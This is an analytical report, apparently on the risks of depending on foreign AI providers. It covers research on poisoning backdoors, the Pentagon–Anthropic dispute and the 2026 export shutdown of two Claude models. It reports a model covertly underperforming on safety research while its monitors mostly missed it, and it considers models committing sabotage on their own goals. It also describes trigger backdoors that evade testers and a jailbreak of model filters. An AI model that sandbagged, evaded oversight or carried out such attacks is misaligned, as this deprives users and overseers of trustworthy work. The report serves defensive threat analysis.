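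In 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

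The experiment suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Larger training sets therefore offer little protection, and poison is harder to find in them. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The trigger phrase, however, only made the models produce gibberish, and they behaved normally without it. The backdoor did not make them leak information, write insecure code or favour anyone. A hospital would notice gibberish at once, so an attacker could use such a backdoor to disrupt a service but not to corrupt it quietly. The team chose a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure, and left open whether the same small number would work for more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

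The leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Companies also filter their data and train the models further after the first stage, and this further training might weaken a backdoor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that poisoning takes few resources, but weak evidence that an outsider could control a commercial model. Each time a provider trains new weights on newly collected text, poisoners get another chance, and the resulting model reaches every customer through an update.

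### Who could detect a harmful change?

Customers, outside testers and people who hold the weights can detect different changes.

| Change | Customer | Outside tester without the weights | Tester with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop in quality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small drop in quality | Only with many test cases | Yes, with a large test | Yes, with a large test |
| Bias on one subject | Perhaps, by comparing notes | Usually | Usually |
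| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | Almost never | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Different weights under the same name | Only if behaviour changes | Only if behaviour changes | Yes, by comparing files |

Small drops in quality are hard to detect. Suppose a hospital tests each version of a model on 200 old cases, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The difference is only six correct answers, 180 versus 174, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, the hospital would need about 1,800 cases for each version, or fewer if it tested both versions on the same cases. Most hospitals don't have that many test cases with answers checked by a doctor.

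In the spring of 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made its work worse, although the models themselves had not changed. One changed how much reasoning the agent did by default. Another, made on 26 March, was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug cleared it at every step for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful, as Willison (2026) recounts. The third, an instruction to be brief, reduced the quality of the code.

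Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation in user feedback, because each change affected different users at different times. It corrected the memory bug on 10 April and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the program from its customers, and its tests were too narrow to catch a 3% fall in quality. One customer, Stella Laurenzo, found evidence of the decline in 6,852 of her recorded sessions, where Claude had begun to study code less before editing it.

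Laurenzo's records showed that something had changed, but not why. Customers who keep logs can catch a gradual decline in performance that a few test questions would miss. But they can't tell an accident from sabotage, which weakens Banerjee and Aarne's view that sabotage is easy to detect. If performance fell by a few per cent during a diplomatic dispute, it would look much like the effects of the bugs in Claude Code.

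Outside testers have more time and skill, but if the harmful behaviour depends on a trigger, they have to find the trigger first. If it were an exact phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ phrases to try, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion tests a second. Testers can do much better if they have some idea of what they are looking for, but they can still miss narrow hidden loyalties, as Lamerton and Roger found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

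The provider can see the model's reasoning and all of its traffic, which helps with detection but does not guarantee it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed one of its models covertly doing worse work on safety research.

People who hold the weights can look inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne judge that this often finds backdoors that questioning the model misses, though attackers could design backdoors to evade it, and searching trillions of weights takes a great deal of computing. A much simpler check is to compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that testers examined. Customers of a hosted model could get the same assurance if the provider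 published the fingerprint and the server's hardware proved which file it was running.

If a model file's fingerprint matches that of the file testers examined, the file has not changed since the test, but any backdoor it contained then is still there. A provider cannot remotely update an open-weight model that a hospital runs on its own machines, but the hospital must find and install fixes itself.

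## Could an AI supplier be used for sabotage in a crisis?

Someone who controls a hidden weakness in a model has reason to save it for a crisis. Using the weakness tends to reveal it, so they may get only one good chance. In normal times, the victim's engineers would find the cause and install another model. During a war or a pandemic, those engineers are busy, each day without the model does more harm, and a replacement takes longer to arrive.

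Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the University of Michigan put this into a formula in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). Let p be the chance that a weakness still works next month if its owner leaves it alone, and q the chance that it still works if the owner uses it. V is the total that the owner can expect to gain from it over time. Using the weakness now lowers the chance of having it later by p − q, so it pays only if the immediate gain exceeds (p − q)V. (This treats later gains as worth as much as early ones.)

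Suppose a weakness in an AI model is worth 1 to an enemy in an ordinary month and 100 in a crisis, and 1% of months bring a crisis. The weakness has a 95% chance of lasting the month if unused and a 10% chance if used. An enemy that waits for a crisis can expect a total value of about 17, while one that strikes every month until the weakness stops working can expect about 2.2. If defenders replaced their models often enough to cut an unused weakness's chance of lasting the month to 50%, waiting would be worth only about 2.0, and the enemy would do slightly better by striking every month.

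Providers retire old models fairly often, which limits how long a backdoor in any one version remains usable. Control of the update channel lasts much longer because it carries over to each new version.

Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah fits this reasoning. Israeli intelligence had secretly sold the group pagers containing explosives, reportedly to set them off at the start of an all-out war. It detonated them on 17 September 2024. American officials told reporters that it acted then because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. The explosions killed at least a dozen people, including two children, and injured thousands.

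### Chinese hackers in American utilities

States also break into computer networks to prepare for sabotage. In February 2024, the American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They mostly used stolen logins and tools already on the computers, so security software had little to detect.

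The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were gaining access in advance so that they could disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. The victims held little that a spy would want, and the hackers looked for ways to move from office computers to the equipment that runs pumps and power lines. Beijing denies involvement. The break-ins are well documented, but their purpose is an inference, since the agencies reported no sabotage.

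Russia used a supplier's network this way in Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, hackers got into the management system of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat and used it to wipe tens of thousands of customers' modems. The Ukrainian armed forces were among the users. Viasat, itself a victim of the attack, had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements. The United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia.

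### Who would do it, and what would stop them

A provider of hosted models could carry out sabotage most easily, since it already controls the update channel, but it probably has the weakest motive. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It would lose much of that value if customers learned that it had used a model to sabotage them. A provider close to bankruptcy, or acting on its government's orders, would have less to lose.

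The home state has stronger motives, but it can usually just forbid a provider to serve foreigners, as the United States did with two models in June 2026. Secret sabotage would be worthwhile only if the state wanted to avoid blame or wanted the victim to keep trusting bad answers. The state would need the provider's cooperation, a legal power to compel it in secret, or agents on the provider's staff. The main deterrent is probably that, if the sabotage were discovered, foreign customers would suspect every AI company in that country.

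An insider needs the right permissions or, as xAI reported in the Grok case, a way around them. Requiring a second person's approval makes sabotage harder, and logs make the insider more likely to be caught. Neither would deter a spy who planned to leave the country before then.

An outside intruder would have to get into the provider's systems, as hackers did at SolarWinds, and stay unnoticed until the crisis. Fear of retaliation restrains state hackers in peacetime, but much less once their country is at war with the target.

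A model could also commit sabotage without a human accomplice. It would need a goal that conflicted with its users' goals, a way to recognise the right moment, and enough skill to hide what it was doing. OpenAI has found one of its models covertly doing worse work on safety research. A model that did the same in military planning would not need updates from the provider, so cutting off the provider's access would not stop it. There is also no obvious way to deter a model with punishment, so the remaining defences are testing and supervision.

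### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

The longest public argument about sabotage by an AI supplier is between Anthropic, an American company, and the US government. The Pentagon and US intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

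Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which fire without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

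The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either disputed use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. On this view, the restrictions protected nobody, and accepting them would let a company set the rules for later disputes.

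The disagreement became urgent after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor whose software used Claude, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, said he was shocked to realise how much the department relied on Claude. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

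On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first option treats a company as a danger, while the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. An hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

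On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

### The claim that Anthropic could interfere during a war

Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. As evidence of the company's intentions, he cited its contract terms, its question about a live operation, and what he called its hostility in the press. He later added that Anthropic had told officials in December they would have to call it in real time to get an exception to its limits. In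 a declaration on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in a sworn declaration that the company had no means of doing this. He said Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or its main contractor and then cannot open, change or switch off that copy, or see what officials type into it. The model can't drift, because it does not learn from new data while in use. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before anyone could use it.

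Ramasamy works for a party to the case, so his word alone is not conclusive. But the Pentagon could examine its own systems, and it gave the California district court no evidence contradicting him. Michael's second declaration, a week after the first, dealt only with updates and no longer mentioned interference during an operation. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the true concern was that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model before delivering it, and had never been real-time access.

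### Does the architecture support the claim?

The answer depends on how the customer receives the model.

| | Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems | An ordinary hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the provider see requests? | No | Often, through its filters and logs |
| Can it switch the model off? | No | Yes |
| Can it block single requests? | No; a monitor records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see | Yes |
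| Who approves a new version? | The cloud operator and the Pentagon | The provider |
| Could it hide behaviour during training? | Yes | Yes |

Michael's first claim, that Anthropic could intervene during an operation, does not fit how the classified system works. His claim that a new version could be poisoned is technically possible. The Pentagon tests each model on prompts that imitate real work, but these tests would probably miss a backdoor. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the one it had.

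Any supplier of a large model could hide something in it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. A ministry that switches suppliers because it fears poisoned models would have the same reason to worry about the new supplier's model.

The first claim does fit an ordinary hosted service. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant any harm, but an ally's health ministry that rents the same service is exposed in the way Michael described.

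### How long replacement would take

President Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit, ending about the start of September. Before the ban, Fortune (2026) cited a report that removing Claude could take months because contractors such as Palantir had built it into their systems. By 1 May, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems. Signing new suppliers was therefore faster than moving the work to them.

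The war in Iran began within days of the break, and the military kept using Claude in it. For months the Pentagon relied in wartime on a supplier it had formally judged a danger, because it could not replace the model faster. When asked on 20 November whether the department still used Claude, Michael said only that it did not use the model for war activities or for the uses Anthropic refused.

Anthropic arguably had its strongest motive for sabotage in those months, because it had lost its standing with the government but its models had not been fully replaced. Instead, it offered to keep supplying them at nominal cost during the transition (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The Pentagon audited its Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not tell the California court that it had found any. This supports the company's account of its intentions, but it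 is a poor test of what a provider that hosts its own models might do, because Anthropic could not access the copies the Pentagon was using.

### Two courts, two answers

The two lawsuits produced opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
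| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Widest term for what they might do | "Subvert" a system | "Manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks failed |
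| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say they were "very close" to a deal, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

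In response to the point about the email, the government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. The appeals court in Washington accepted similar reasoning. The majority noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety and broke with the company only when it refused the contract term.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the two-judge majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse tasks, however "noble" its intentions. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called this a certainty rather than a risk. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a clean break instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith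 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate deployed copies, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and might supply updates.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. On the majority's reading, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that the ruling might cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

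The majority's approach has some merit for a threat model, because a dependent society needs to know what a supplier could do to a service whatever its motives. It is much harsher as grounds for a ban, since nearly every company that sends out updates would qualify. For example, a Dutch ministry that applied Katsas's test to its hosted American models would have to call all of them supply-chain risks.

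The Washington ruling leaves the ban on Claude in Pentagon work in force, while the California court has permanently blocked the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had apparently not decided by the start of December.

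### Is any wartime sabotage on record?

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone deliberately sabotaging a model in wartime through its provider. In the Anthropic case, the government argued that the company might do so, but never claimed that it had.

This record is short because armed forces have used these models in operations for only a couple of years. It is also more reliable for outages, which are hard to hide, than for small drops in quality, which users may never report.

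## What happened when a government cut off access to two models?

There is a documented case of access being openly withdrawn, but not of wartime sabotage. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred it from letting foreigners use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Within hours the company had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

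### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, but Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, went only to approved organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's filters. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

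Researchers at Amazon did find a narrower one. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) places the events that followed within about 24 hours. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also competes with it. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone, and the talks ended with a 90-minute ultimatum, according to press reports cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*. Then the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the letter.

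The government required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", anywhere. Under the export rules, that means anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement covered a French engineer working in Anthropic's offices on a visa, but not a French colleague with a green card. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that keeping foreign staff away from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

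The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. Filtering by country would have let a Chinese student in Boston keep using the models while blocking an American in Paris. Business customers made checking harder still, because many pass on requests from their own staff and software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such companies might have to block foreign employees and contractors who used the models even indirectly. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

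### How export law reached a running model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a tool in the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It works like this:

1. Commerce tells one company, in writing and in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first.
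2. The requirement applies immediately, so the company must stop until it has a licence.
3. If the customer is abroad, sending the item out of the country is the export.
4. If the foreigner is in the United States, the deemed-export rule applies. Releasing controlled technology to that person counts as an export to their home country. An American chip company that shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in Texas has, in law, sent them to India.

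Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never used one against every foreigner.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its legal citations were odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a section about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the licence requirement to Britons and Canadians too. He identified no military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better.

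The harder problem is whether someone who asks a hosted model a question and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling.

| What Commerce controls | Which foreigners it affects | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Staff who can reach them; ordinary users never receive them | Strongest, since the weights are the technology itself |
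| Dangerous answers | Users who get instructions for a cyberattack | Arguable, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Weakest, because foreigners' use of online software has not traditionally counted |

The letter fell in the last row. Commerce could defend it by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a competitor rebuild much of a model, access to it starts to look like a transfer of technology.

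But the regulations treat a similar case differently. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Commerce also wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. And in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that legislators doubted the existing law was enough, though they sometimes pass bills only to clarify the law.

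Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute supported the order and that a step this large needed clear permission from Congress. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled in late July.

### A cyber weapon, or routine bug-hunting?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly set out the government's case. According to Sacks, as reported by Rozenshtein, a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get past Fable 5's guardrails, which made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it wanted to keep its consumer product on sale. He said the government then reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

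Anthropic's own descriptions of its models support part of this reasoning. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with filters added. An official who heard from Amazon that the filters had failed could reasonably worry that the public now had access to this ability and that attackers could use it while officials checked the report. Anthropic also concedes that nobody can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

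Anthropic replied that the filters had not failed in any important way. On 12 June it described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. By 30 June, after reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic had disclosed that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. It said that all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

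Which account is right depends on whether the bypass unlocked abilities that weaker models lacked. Anthropic tested this, but it was judging its own product and compared the models only on the flaws in Amazon's report. Someone who used the bypass on harder targets might have got more help from Fable 5 than from Haiku. Anthropic says this would not have worked because the bypass unlocked only borderline requests, which its filters block as a precaution.

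Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The government has published far less. Rasser could not establish the technical details of Amazon's claim, or whether any third party had validated it. Anthropic's narrower account is more convincing on the public evidence, but most of that evidence appeared after Lutnick had to decide.

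Some people suspected a different motive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking skills, and the order came three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Rasser thinks an objective observer could conclude that personal animosity played a part, but there is no direct evidence that animosity drove Lutnick's decision.

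### The exemptions and the return

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer filters, therefore came back first, to approved American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

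Published accounts differ on when the shutdown ended. Some count to 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, and others to 1 July, when Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Rasser's figure of 18 days uses the earlier date, but users were without the model for 19 days. Customers who rented Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore access through those companies as quickly as possible.

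Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work already under way. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

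### What users abroad lost

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers abruptly lost the use of tools built on Fable 5. It named none of them and described no harm to patients or bank customers. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some businesses were already using the models in live workflows, which stopped mid-task.

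The damage was probably small, mainly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few services could have come to depend on it, and most users could go back to the model they had used the previous weekend. We can therefore learn from the shutdown whether a government can withdraw a model, but little about what would happen to a hospital that had relied on one for a year.

Security teams lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find weaknesses and test their defences. More than 80 security leaders, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions. They argued that the order slowed the repair of software flaws while Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model they considered only slightly less capable, remained freely available,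 including to attackers.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Next Web reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a special arrangement. An anonymous briefing is weaker evidence than a formal refusal, but no British exemption followed. Insiders expected Trump to drop the restriction for everyone instead, and he did.

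The June order treated all foreigners alike, although many people had assumed that close allies would fare better. *Europe 2031*, a scenario published the day before the order, imagined the United States granting access in tiers, with Britain at the top because of its intelligence ties and most EU countries below it, according to the New Statesman (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the order had direct implications for defence, since the most capable models were being used in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

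On 7 July Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used the episode to criticise the government's plans. MPs said in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. The chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that partners could cut off access on a whim. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026), the committee also cited later limits on OpenAI's newest models. It wanted the government to decide where Britain must own a capability and where access through a partner is enough, but did not ask for every part of an AI system to be built at home.

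Building data centres in Britain would not have helped, because the country does not control most of the computing capacity it hosts. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) found that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%.

In August the Financial Times reported that ministers had ordered an urgent estimate of what Britain would lose if it could not use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials were looking at the economy and cybersecurity and expected to finish within weeks, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. A source quoted in the report thought that going without a new model for even a few weeks would hurt the economy, but gave no figure. As of early December the government does not appear to have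 published a result.

In October, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, told Narayan that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with no say over the technology, Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reported. The council recommended keeping access to the leading foreign models while exploring a publicly governed British one.

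### Europe's anger, and talks without a result

French politicians from opposing parties reacted similarly. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, called France a digital colony of the United States. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but added that its measures should not discriminate against partners.

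European leaders had a chance to settle the matter days after the order, when they met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, they did not discuss the order and reached no conclusion. The company and the US government negotiated an end to the shutdown without Europe, which was affected by the outcome. The Commission had only just announced measures to build up European cloud and AI capacity, and the shutdown gave it a new argument for them.

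### Did Washington throw a kill switch?

The French MP Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", meaning that Washington had shown it could and would turn off Europe's technology. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, also worries about dependence but thinks this reading is wrong. Officials wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, and American law gave them no quick way to order that. Emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as regulators recall a drug. Export law was available at once, but it can only restrict foreigners' access. The United States drew the same line in the 1990s, when it limited exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it.

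The shutdown also hit Americans as hard as anyone, which suggests it wasn't meant to punish Europe. Washington had reasons not to do so. Kerry (2026) points out that the order undercut the administration's policy of selling American AI to the world. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls drive buyers towards other countries' products, even inferior ones.

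Christakis's case has two weak points. It relies on press reports for what officials first requested, and the order as written would have let Americans keep both models. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. When Commerce began making exceptions, approved American organisations came first. Christakis himself criticises the nationality rule, which did nothing about an American criminal but shut out a French specialist defending a hospital network.

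The most likely explanation is that the US government acted against a model it thought dangerous, or a company it distrusted, and gave no weight to its allies. That is less alarming than a deliberate attack on Europe, because it makes a repeat for political purposes less likely. But it also means a threat model should list a safety scare in the provider's home country as a cause of withdrawal, alongside hostility. Allied governments had no warning of the cutoff, and users had a few hours at most. No one outside the government knew the criteria for it, so no customer could have predicted which model would be next. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this unpredictability as a problem in itself.

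Because providers could not sort users by nationality, Washington could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, which gave foreigners some protection. Fakti reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, found this somewhat encouraging but warned that the United States could still use access as leverage. Once providers can check nationality, the same letter would cut off only foreigners.

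When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to a letter from the head of Britain's AI Security Institute. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported a senior US official's explanation that "they're American companies". The public could still use the models, which went on sale on 22 September.

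In October Narayan announced that the institute could test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that this followed lobbying of the US government. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had regained access by asking, an approach that had failed in June, and had no guarantee of keeping it.

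### The rules since June

American policy was officially voluntary at the time. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a framework for testing leading models up to 30 days before release. It secretly set the threshold for which models count, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have since accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. The government could therefore refuse a foreign bank access to a model without any public order.

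Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With a shared scale, officials might have asked for a patch, but they would still have made the final decision.

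Some proposals would write the power to block a model into law. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block models that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency with remedies ranging from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then impose temporary measures. These would lapse unless the agency justified them in writing within 30 days, and courts could review them.

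In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause that would override some state laws.

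A court hearing would probably have prevented or at least delayed the June shutdown, because the government would have had to show its evidence to a judge. Rasser's agency might also have prevented it. In a real emergency, though, foreign users would still have little time. Even if the agency announced each urgent review when it began, a hospital that needs three weeks to replace a model would get only three days' notice.

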